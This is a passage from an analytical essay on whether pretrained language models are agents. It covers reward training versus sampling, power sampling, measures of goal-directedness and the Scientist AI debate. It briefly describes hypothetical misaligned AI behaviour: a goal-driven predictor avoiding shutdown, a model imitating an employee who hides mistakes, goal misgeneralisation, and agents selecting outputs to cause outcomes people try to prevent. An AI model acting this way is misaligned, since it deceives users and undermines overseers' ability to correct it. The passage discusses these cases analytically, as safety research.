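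### Repeated sampling and reward training

Rejection sampling is practical for many mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare pretrained models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their measure, pass@k, is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. For programming and visual reasoning, they mostly started from models that already had some instruction training.

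The reward-trained models did better than the starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models did better when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics benchmark than its reward-trained version. In a 7-billion-parameter model studied more closely, reward training raised the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell.

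A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a pretrained model solves each problem 5% of the time, and reward training raises this to 90% for one problem but lowers it to zero for the other. On the first attempt, the pretrained model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model can solve only one.

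Exact conditioning couldn't produce this crossing, because a model conditioned on a correct answer would solve on its first attempt every problem the original model could ever solve. Yue and colleagues measured how far real training falls short of this by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the pretrained model's pass@256. On held-out problems similar to the training set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points for all six algorithms they tried. Reward training therefore amortises conditioning partially and unevenly, since the trained model needs far fewer samples to solve some problems but no longer solves others.

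The distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues predicted for training without a KL penalty is probably only part of the explanation for the loss of variety. Most of this closer study used no KL penalty, but adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore its variety didn't close the gap either.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the pretrained models. They acknowledge that pass@k proves little when k is large, since random typing would eventually produce any answer, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. Because a model can also guess the final answer to a mathematics problem, they checked by hand the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that the pretrained model solved. They found at least one sound solution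 for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of six on a much harder competition, leaving out one ambiguous case.

The evidence that the pretrained model would readily write the trained model's solutions is thinner. It comes from comparing probabilities on two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer reward training would surpass the pretrained models, and suggest that better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might be necessary. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike reward training, raised the whole pass@k curve. This fits the coverage account, because those solutions bring in new data.

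*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests a different emphasis in its subtitle, which credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make". The two positions are closer than they look. If a solution depends on five decisions and the pretrained model makes each one correctly 1% of the time, the solution is possible but turns up only once in ten billion attempts. Reward training that made those five decisions common would add no new step, yet in practice would let the model solve a problem it couldn't solve before. For the same reason, the long-task agents now in use, which are post-trained, show what developers can reach from a predictor, not what one conditioning step gives.

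### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to get better answers from a pretrained model without training it or checking its answers. They draw complete answers from the power distribution, which raises each answer's probability to a power α and rescales the results to add up to one. With α = 4, this is the same as drawing four independent answers and conditioning on all four being identical, so it favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

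Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power differs from lowering the sampling temperature at each token. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has a 60% probability and leads to six equally likely answers, each with a probability of 10%. Opening B has a 40% probability and leads to one answer. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power gives A 84% of the total. Raising those of the complete answers to the fourth power gives B 98%, because B's one answer is four times as probable as any of A's. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the power distribution gives more weight to tokens that lead to a few very probable futures than to tokens that lead to many less probable ones. An algorithm has to look ahead to choose the opening, so this kind of conditioning also takes extra computation.

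Exact sampling from the power distribution is intractable, so Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. In its standard form, the algorithm takes a draft answer, picks a position at random, regenerates everything after it, and then accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. After enough rounds, the drafts approximately follow the power distribution. Karan and Du report that the final answers were about as accurate as those of a model post-trained with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes more accurate. If this holds widely, the pretrained model can achieve much of the gain in single-attempt accuracy that reward training provides by using more computation per answer.

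A later test was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* applied the method with α = 4 to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, takes no more compute than ordinary sampling.

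| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling on the newer problems but only matched greedy decoding, and it didn't help on the older ones. It also raised the proportion of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, since repetitive text is highly probable under the model. The test used one small model on very hard problems, so it doesn't overturn Karan and Du's results, but it shows that the method can fail where the model's most probable answers are seldom correct.

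Other researchers have made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the original algorithm as too slow to deploy, and generates a group of answers in parallel, steering them towards the power distribution one token at a time. It matched or exceeded the original's accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few clustered points where the next token is very uncertain. Their algorithm concentrates its revisions there and skips passages where there is little uncertainty. An answer of 1,000 tokens may contain only a few dozen such points, which helps explain why the computation needed in practice can be far less than the answer's length suggests.

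None of these methods conditions on success, because they use the model's own probabilities in place of a checker. They favor the same answer as conditioning does when the usual answer is right. In the chess example, however, conditioning on a win made the bishop sacrifice more probable, whereas raising the recorded probabilities to the fourth power would cut it from 20% to 0.4%. Power sampling would change nothing on the 100-switch lock, where every setting is equally probable.

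## Whether a predictor without a condition has an objective

A predictor may have no objective of its own even if it does much of the planning needed for success. This is the usual objection to the strong reading, on which the predictor is already an agent.

"Objective" here can mean the training loss, the purpose of the network's computation (which may include planning), or a preference about the world, which is a tendency to choose outputs because of what they lead to. The strong reading requires the third. A chess predictor might be trained only to make accurate forecasts, and might search through continuations to make them, without preferring that either side win.

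### What log loss rewards

Pretraining usually minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever came next. Suppose a predictor learns from hospital records in which 30% of patients relapsed, and nothing in the records indicates which ones. A forecast of 30% for every patient gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 10% and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of zero gives an infinite loss if even one patient relapses, even though most patients recover.

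If q(x) is how often outcome x occurs in the records and p(x) is the predictor's probability for it, the average loss is

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The predictor can't change H(q), the entropy of the records, while the records are fixed. Training can therefore reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the predictor's probabilities match the frequencies in the records.

The loss also includes no preference between outcomes. If 70% of the patients had relapsed, the best forecast would be 70% and the average loss would again be 0.61, even though more than twice as many people would have fallen ill.

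In its simplest form, reward training changes the network's parameters in the direction that makes an action more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed. Log loss training also changes them in the direction that makes each recorded item more probable, but without scaling the change by any reward that followed.

The next item in training always comes from recorded data, whatever the network predicted. Training adds up the loss over a whole text, so a transformer can learn to prepare information at one word that helps it predict later words. But the text is already written, so the network's outputs can't make those later words easier to predict, and training can't reward it for doing so.

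### The simulator view

Since 2022, the best-known argument that a predictor has no goal has been the simulator view, which compares the predictor to a law of physics. The same physical laws govern a falling rock and a person running to catch a train, but we don't attribute the person's goal to the laws. Likewise, a network can continue a tenant's letter demanding repairs as readily as the landlord's letter refusing them. On this view, the goals belong to the characters in the text, not to the network.

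The network's predictions don't favour the characters either. In an adventure story, the most probable continuation may be that the villain's plan fails through an oversight, so an accurate predictor writes the oversight. It can also imitate people much less competent than it is. Better prediction therefore doesn't bring the network closer to any one character's goal.

We might still describe the network as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Supporters of the simulator view reply that pretraining on fixed data never rewards these behaviours, so we don't need to assume the network has this goal.

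Goal agnosticism is the related idea that a predictor has no preferences about the world that persist from one prompt to the next. Its supporters point to the amount of feedback in pretraining. A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 separate corrections, so a hidden aim that distorted the predictions would usually raise the loss. Reward training may give one score for the whole text, so the network can reach that score in many more ways.

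This argument makes a hidden aim less likely but can't rule one out. Two networks could give identical predictions on every training text but behave differently in some situation the texts never contained. Their losses would be equal, so we can't use the loss to determine which one training produced. The simulator view assumes that the network keeps predicting in new situations as it did in training, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

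### Aims and planning learned from the records

Even if the network has no lasting preference, an ordinary prompt usually conditions it on someone who does, without anyone adding a success variable. For example, a letter that begins by complaining about a broken boiler probably comes from a tenant who wants it repaired, so a good predictor continues with arguments for the repair.

The effect can be strong after little text. Suppose half the players in a set of chess records try to win and half try to lose, and each good move is four times as probable from a player who is trying to win. Before the first move, the predictor's forecasts average the two groups. After five good moves, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the player is trying to win, and the predictor plays accordingly. After five bad moves, it would play to lose instead. The predictor therefore has no objective across all prompts, but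 that is a poor guide to what it will do in a particular game.

Another reply is that predicting people who plan may require planning. To predict a grandmaster's move in a new position, a network may have to work out which moves are good. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of such internal computation. In one, a network trained to predict Othello moves developed a representation of the board that influenced its predictions. Others found that language models select some later words before generating the words in between.

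But a forecaster can work out a plan without sharing the plan's goal. A detective may work out the best way into a bank in order to predict where a burglar will strike. In chess, we can test for this difference by asking a predictor for a weak player's next move. Even if the predictor has found the best move, it should give that move a low probability if weak players seldom see it, whereas an agent trying to win would play it. A different prompt, or further training, can still make use of the predictor's planning ability.

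### Preferences inside and outside the forecast

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) compares two ways of giving a probabilistic model a goal. Control as inference keeps the model's forecasts accurate and adds a separate success variable. Active inference biases the forecasts instead of adding a variable, so that the model gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers.

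The courier with three routes could use either control as inference or active inference. Under control as inference, the courier's model accurately predicts how late the parcel will be on each route, and conditioning on acceptance then favours the bridge. Under active inference, the model might assign a probability of 0.665 to the parcel arriving on time, 0.245 to it arriving one minute late and 0.090 to it arriving two minutes late, whatever the state of the roads. The courier then acts to make this forecast come true.

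An active inference agent chooses actions that minimise

−E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))]

Here o is a future observation, s is a hidden fact, p̃ is the biased forecast and q is what the agent currently believes. The first term is small when the agent is likely to observe what it prefers. The second favors observations that change its beliefs. In the earlier example of a button that gives a reward of either 2 or −2 every time, one press shows which of two equally likely rewards the button gives, and that information is worth log 2, or 0.69. This is the value of information that O'Donoghue and colleagues found missing from control as inference.

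The two methods remain closely related. Millidge and colleagues show that if the bias goes into the probability of an observation given the hidden state, active inference has the same objective that control as inference has in a fully observed task.

They don't discuss pretrained predictors, but their distinction suggests what to look for in one. Suppose a flood closes the courier's bridge. Given this news, a predictor fitted to delivery records assigns a higher probability to a late parcel. An active inference agent would keep its preferred forecast and look for a way to fulfil it. A pretrained predictor therefore resembles the model in control as inference before anyone adds the success variable. Its forecasts may look optimistic because it was fitted to the results of couriers who try to be punctual and usually succeed.

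Reward fine-tuning strengthens the resemblance to active inference. It builds the preference into the output distribution, so a model fine-tuned to answer complaints politely no longer accurately predicts how people answered them in the original records. If post-training generally works this way, it should make models worse at prediction.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained on human feedback, using nine collections of text. The versions trained on human feedback were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on chat data similar to their training data. Training both versions further on the target texts didn't close the gap.

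The post-trained models were much better at predicting themselves. On text they had generated, they gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the pretrained models. Li and colleagues argue that a system acting towards a long-term goal needs to make its own future actions predictable, so the trade-off between predicting and acting may be fundamental. This fits the three-card game, where predicting random later play led to a poor opening. But worse prediction isn't evidence of a preference about the world, since a model fine-tuned to write only recipes would also become worse at predicting the news.

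*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models predict human choices. Pretrained models matched people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison, and the gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned versions widened over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Log loss rewards a model for matching everything people do, including their mistakes, while post-training usually has a narrower target.

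### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a system's behaviour and ask how well the hypothesis that it pursues a given goal predicts that behaviour. For each level of success, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. In standard sequential tasks, these are the policies of entropy-regularised control, with a parameter β that sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

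MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

where π_β is the constructed policy and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does. The score is therefore the improvement over predicting the system's actions by blind guessing.

In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

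MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A predictor training on fixed records therefore scores zero for every goal about the recorded world, whatever it computes internally. The same network can score above zero when its outputs move chess pieces, so the score depends on the setting as well as the network.

The measure can also score a habit as if it were a goal. The chess players described earlier retreated a bishop 80% of the time, although the sacrifice won more often. If we hold the winning rates fixed, a policy that mildly prefers losing predicts these players perfectly. A predictor that copies them scores 0.19 with respect to winning, the same as the mouse, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Conditioning on a win lowers the score to 0.11. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives negative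 scores to policies that do worse than chance. With that variant, conditioning raises the score from −0.19 to −0.11.

They tested the measure only in a small grid world and warn that applying it to the text a language model writes would reveal little. Any system with fixed responses perfectly maximises some utility function over its own outputs, so the score is informative only if the goal concerns something beyond the text.

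Everitt and colleagues separate goal-directedness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm. The model achieves 16.5 cm, half of the possible improvement over random, so its score is 0.5. To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated the result of using all of them properly.

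Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in early 2025 scored below 1. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property.

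All eight models were post-trained. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt, so it can't show whether the model had a goal beforehand. A pretrained predictor imitating a careless builder would score low even if its predictions were perfect.

Behaviour alone leaves such cases ambiguous, so Arghal and colleagues also examined a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if it was responding to the task. They could decode a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long from its internal activity, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with the map.

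When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it collected the useless key in 17% of them. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in games and stories, so the model could have learned from text a tendency to collect them that competes with the stated goal. The experiment had no pretrained model for comparison, so it can't establish where the tendency came from.

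### Recovering from a bad start

One proposed test of whether a model is an agent or a predictor is to fill its prompt with examples of it acting poorly, then let it continue. An agent should do its best from that point, because earlier mistakes don't make further mistakes useful. A predictor should infer that a poor performer produced the examples and continue in the same way. In the chess records with players who wanted to lose, five bad moves would make the predictor almost certain to keep losing.

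Neither result would be conclusive, since an agent might infer that the user wanted more bad examples, and a predictor might recover because its training data contained many people correcting their mistakes. The test is most informative when it compares the same model before and after post-training.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes something close to this comparison, although it doesn't present it as a test of agency. Pretrained models tried to repair real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500. Each model continued a log that began with the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's attempt. A program ran each command and added the result to the log. The opening steps didn't reveal the solution, but they conditioned the predictor on a competent worker.

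| Percentage | Qwen3.5-35B, pretrained | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, pretrained | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem in one attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Tested the code | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid revision after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |

The pretrained models usually tested their code, as programmers do, but made a valid revision after fewer than a third of failed tests. Post-training roughly doubled that rate. Acting differently because an action failed is closer to the narrow definition of an agent than running a test is, so we would expect this difference if post-training made the models more responsive to outcomes. But making a valid revision also takes skill, so the difference could also reflect better coding. Qin and colleagues call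 the comparison descriptive because the two kinds of model ran in different software, and the pretrained models got a hint if they repeated an action or tried to submit without changing anything.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) gave pretrained models a simple program for taking actions and found that post-trained models did better when each had only a few attempts per task. With up to 128 attempts, the pretrained models overtook the post-trained ones on most benchmarks, which suggests that they lacked reliability more than the ability to succeed. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, and this result extends it to tasks with many actions.

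Qin and colleagues also followed one model through pretraining. Its single-attempt success rate was 10.2% at the end of the second stage and rose to 27.3% in the third. The third stage introduced both records resembling agents' attempts at tasks and training on longer texts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the gain came before post-training, so a model can become much better at acting without any reward for the success of its own actions.

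## Whether the agency belongs to whoever sets the condition

If a pretrained predictor has no objective of its own, the reward or success event that the conditioned policy needs must come from outside it. Nothing in the predictor determines which one to use. In the first chess example, conditioning on a win raised the probability of the bishop sacrifice from 20% to about 27%. Conditioning on a loss would lower it to 11%, assuming no draws, and the same predictor works equally well for both calculations. On this view, the predictor is an instrument, and the only agent is the person who sets the condition.

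Whoever sets the condition supplies the goal, but choosing a goal is often much easier than finding actions that achieve it. The predictor finds those actions, whereas a map leaves its user to plan the route.

### Choosing a goal and finding the actions

We can measure both contributions in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits settle a choice among 1,024. Suppose a building has 1,000 locks like the one described earlier, each with 100 switches and a single setting that opens it. A user who asks a system to open lock 417 supplies about 10 bits, enough to pick out one lock among 1,000. A random setting opens that lock with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the inference supplies 100 bits by finding the right one.

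More generally, if a predictor's unconditioned attempts succeed with probability p, making it succeed every time takes −log₂ p bits of selection. When success is yes-or-no, this is also the KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and the original one. Conditioning the chess predictor on a win takes only 0.86 bits, because White won 55% of the recorded games.

The probability in this formula must be the probability of success, not of the particular actions taken. Any sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but getting it involves no selection if any other sequence would have done as well.

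A user can also supply much more than the goal. If the request includes the correct setting for lock 417, the user has supplied all 100 bits and the system only has to copy them. If the request gives the positions of 90 switches, the inference supplies the remaining 10 bits. "Instrument" describes a predictor well when it types out a letter its user dictates, but poorly when the user asks only for a letter that will get the boiler repaired.

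The count doesn't show which part of a system selected the setting. In rejection sampling, the lock and the program that checks each attempt do the selecting, whereas the network does it when the predictor gives the right setting immediately. Some of the competence may also come from the people whose attempts were recorded. If half the recorded attempts on lock 417 succeeded because locksmiths made them, conditioning on success adds only one bit to what the locksmiths already knew.

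Bengio and colleagues similarly say that the statistical signature of intention is reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Opening lock 417 on the first try would fit this description. It would be strong evidence that something had aimed to open the lock, but it wouldn't show whether the aim belonged to the user, the predictor or both.

### The employee comparison

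People also receive goals from others. A manager tells a courier to get a parcel across town by noon, and the courier picks a route, finds the bridge closed and goes another way. Nobody would deny that the courier is an agent because the manager set the goal. The manager may have got the goal from a customer, who may have got it from an employer. If agents couldn't receive their goals from outside, few people at work would be agents.

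The usual reply is that a person has standing goals between instructions. The courier wants to be paid, get home safely and perhaps find a better job. These goals explain why the courier follows the instruction and might refuse a dangerous one. A predictor has no comparable goals when nobody is querying it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a more technical version of this reply, arguing that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that tracks which goal the agent has. The predictor it proposes, called Scientist AI, starts afresh with every query and has no memory that could carry a goal from one query to the next, so two identical queries get the same answer whatever happened between them.

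The reply establishes an important difference between a predictor and an employee, but it doesn't show that only the chooser is an agent. Under the narrow definition, an agent doesn't have to invent its goal or keep it after the task ends. An employee with no memory of yesterday could still do a job by rereading the instruction every morning. Likewise, a program can include the original instruction and all the results so far in each new query, so the text preserves the goal even though the network doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that somebody could turn the predictor into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next query.

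Standing goals matter more for safety. An employee may hide a mistake to avoid being fired, while a predictor with no standing goals has no such reason. But it may still imitate an employee who has one. If a user asks for the email a successful salesman would send, the result may push the product with the highest commission. The user didn't ask for that goal, which came from the people in the training data.

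### From one prompt to a program that sets goals

How well "instrument" describes a system depends on who chooses its condition and how often. Suppose a bookshop owner asks a predictor every morning which books to order so that they will sell. The owner reads the answer, decides whether it makes sense and places the order. The predictor may contain far more information about books than the owner has, but the owner sets the goal each day and approves every action. The predictor is therefore an instrument in much the same sense as a reference book, although it also recommends what to order.

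Now suppose the owner writes the instruction once and goes on holiday. A program queries the predictor each morning, places the orders and adds the sales figures to the next query. When a publisher goes bankrupt, the system finds another supplier. The owner chose the general goal but not this response, and may not have known it was possible. The predictor is still an instrument, since it would follow a different instruction just as readily. But the predictor, instruction and program together select orders because of what the orders lead to, so the whole system is an agent in the narrow sense and no longer a mere instrument.

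Running unattended isn't enough to give a system agency of its own. A thermostat also pursues a fixed goal for months, but its designer wrote the rule that determines when the heating goes on. The bookshop system differs because its inference finds actions that nobody specified.

A developer could also build the condition into the network, for example by fine-tuning it to write advice that leads to high sales. As the formula for reward fine-tuning shows, this changes the output probabilities themselves. If the owner then asks which of two novels is better written, the answer may still favour the one that sells better, because leaving the goal out of the prompt no longer removes it. The predictor itself is then no longer a "mere instrument", because it no longer works equally well for every condition.

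We can't always move the agency from the user to the developer who chose the reward, because training can make the network follow a condition that nobody set. Suppose every book that sold well in the training examples was a new release. The network might learn to favour new releases instead of books likely to sell, and nobody would notice until customers who prefer classics stopped buying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls such cases goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended in training and testing but pursues something else in use.

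A program can also pick the conditions. The owner might ask only for a profitable shop, and a program might use the predictor to generate possible subgoals, select one and condition the next round of actions on it. The owner still supplies the goal, but only at the most general level. If the program picks 500 subgoals in a year, each from 1,000 candidates, those choices amount to about 5,000 bits, compared with the owner's original 10.

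In such a system, goals and competence are harder to separate. Attracting more schoolteachers is a new goal, but it is also a way to make the shop profitable. If every subgoal serves the owner's purpose, we can count all 5,000 bits as competence. If some don't, the system has chosen goals of its own, and the owner may find it hard to tell which ones those are without reviewing the subgoals.

### Whether a non-agentic predictor stays non-agentic in use

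The debate about Scientist AI raises the same problem as a design question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: the ability to act on the world, intelligence and goal-directedness. It argues that a system needs all three to pose a risk of humans losing control, so removing any one should remove most of that risk. The proposal removes goal-directedness and also limits the system's ability to act by restricting its outputs to probabilities.

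The paper defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning is goal-directed, while a classifier or language model fitted only by log loss is not. A classifier does have a preference if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. The paper adds that a program can use even a purely pretrained language model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into the prompt at every step and carrying out what the model predicts a person with that goal would do. It warns that users might do this by accident.

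In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. It would be easy to train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and we could turn it into a chess player without changing the network, just by calling its outputs moves instead of classifications. The commenter concluded that finding one perspective from which a system isn't an agent tells us very little.

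A defender of the distinction answered that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. Its outputs must therefore depend on how people will respond. The outputs of a truthful question-answering system don't, because they have to meet a standard of accuracy that is independent of how people respond.

Suppose a courier can take the bridge or a slower route through the market, and always takes the one an adviser doesn't recommend. An adviser who wanted the parcel to arrive on time would recommend the market. A truthful predictor asked for the fastest route would still name the bridge, and the parcel would be late. This test distinguishes two systems that would give an ordinary courier the same advice.

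Control as inference complicates the defence, however. Suppose the records include this courier's past behaviour, and the user instead asks what the adviser recommended, given that the parcel arrived on time. The accurate answer is the market. If a program then gives the courier that answer as its recommendation, the parcel arrives on time. Both of the predictor's answers are accurate, but the second depends on how the courier will respond. So requiring accuracy keeps outcomes from influencing the answers only if the questions don't ask which output leads to success.

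Another participant wondered whether a model and a way of using it could together be an agent when neither is one alone. The contrary courier's advisory system is close to an example. The predictor only outputs probabilities and the program only copies an answer, but together they select a recommendation because of the outcome it leads to.

Feedback makes the case stronger. A system that is asked once for a route and never updated can't react if a bridge closes. If a program reports the closure and asks again, the conditioned predictor can suggest another route, so the program and predictor together keep working towards the goal. The defender in the discussion agreed that such a loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning over long tasks, but was much less worried about asking a predictor for a single plan. The first commenter thought that even without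 feedback, any consistent path from a predictor's answers to events in the world makes it easy to build some kind of agent by accident.

They also disagreed about how much the training method matters. The defender described a spectrum. At one end is a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. Current reinforcement learning for language models is some way from that end, with shorter tasks and less connection to the world. At the other end are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, not on what those outputs cause. An agent could still emerge there, for instance by imitating the outputs of a system from the opposite end, but the defender thought it much less likely.

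A third commenter suggested that if non-agentic training is less efficient, developers who need a certain level of ability will have to use more computation, which might itself make agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion had measured the net effect. The spectrum is still a plausible guide to which networks will develop goals of their own, but not to what a program can do with a network that has none.

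### Replies from 2026

The newer paper by Bengio and colleagues mainly addresses the possibility that a predictor acquires a harmful goal that nobody gave it. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a safety filter would make a specified harm more likely than a set limit allows. Their central bound is

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that proportion. If one in a billion such predictors were dangerous and training could make them at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

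The bound is simple once we have R and C, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because causing a difficult harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. These are plausibility arguments, and nobody has measured either number for a large network.

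The earlier paper made a related argument from simplicity. Each additional bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so 10 bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less probable. The bit count for the locks suggests a weakness in this argument. If a theory already describes how people plan, which takes many bits, naming a goal for that planning might add only a few more. The data would still count against the theory if the hidden goal made its predictions worse.

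Neither argument applies when a user supplies the goal. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out deliberate misuse, the safety of agentic programs built around the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. Their result could therefore hold exactly even if the bookshop system, built on the same predictor, competently pursued a harmful instruction.

*AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the complete system has agency and assigns it to the surrounding code, which receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. If the code proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and fixed safety criteria determine whether the installation can go ahead, needs human approval or must stop.

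This division makes the goal easier to inspect, since a person can read it in the code. Whether the code also supplies the competence depends on how it plans. If it gets each plan by prompting the predictor for what a successful engineer did next, the predictor does most of the selecting. Inspecting the code would then reveal the system's goal, but not why it chose a particular way of pursuing it.

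### Why the answer depends on the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether any system is an agent depends on choices made by the person describing it. The paper starts from a standard definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that judging each condition requires a choice, and calls the four choices together a reference frame.

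The boundary is the easiest to see. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also cite the computer scientist Nan Jiang's result that moving a learning system's boundary can change basic quantities, including its optimal policy.

For the bookshop, different boundaries give these answers:

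| Boundary drawn around | Where the goal is | Places orders and receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained network | Outside | No |
| The network and the written instruction | Inside | No |
| The network, instruction and ordering program | Inside | Yes |
| All of these and the owner | Inside, and open to revision | Yes |

Someone who calls the predictor only an instrument may be describing the first row, while someone who calls the system an agent may be describing the third. Both can be right, and they really disagree only if they have the same boundary in mind.

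The other conditions involve similar choices. Whether a causal model identifies an agent can depend on which variables it includes. We also have to choose what counts as a meaningful goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C acts as if it wanted 20°C. A fixed policy is adaptive if that means its actions vary with the situation, but not if it means its response to a given situation can change.

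*Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It treats the agent as the system whose physical links to the rest of the world we leave out of our description. If someone compresses a gas with a piston, we usually call the person an agent and don't ask what caused the push, although wind could also have compressed the gas. Similarly, calling the bookshop owner the sole agent leaves out whatever led the owner to want more sales, and we could leave out the predictor's causes in the same way.

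*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a 2026 reply, objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, so it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead to divide information processing into three ordered classes and attribute genuine agency only to systems capable of the highest.

The objection is too strong, because a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger's speed, for example, is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground. Classifying how a system processes information also requires deciding what belongs to the system. But Abel and colleagues haven't shown that agency is as well defined relative to a frame as speed is. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, offer no formal proof and leave open how to choose a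 good frame.

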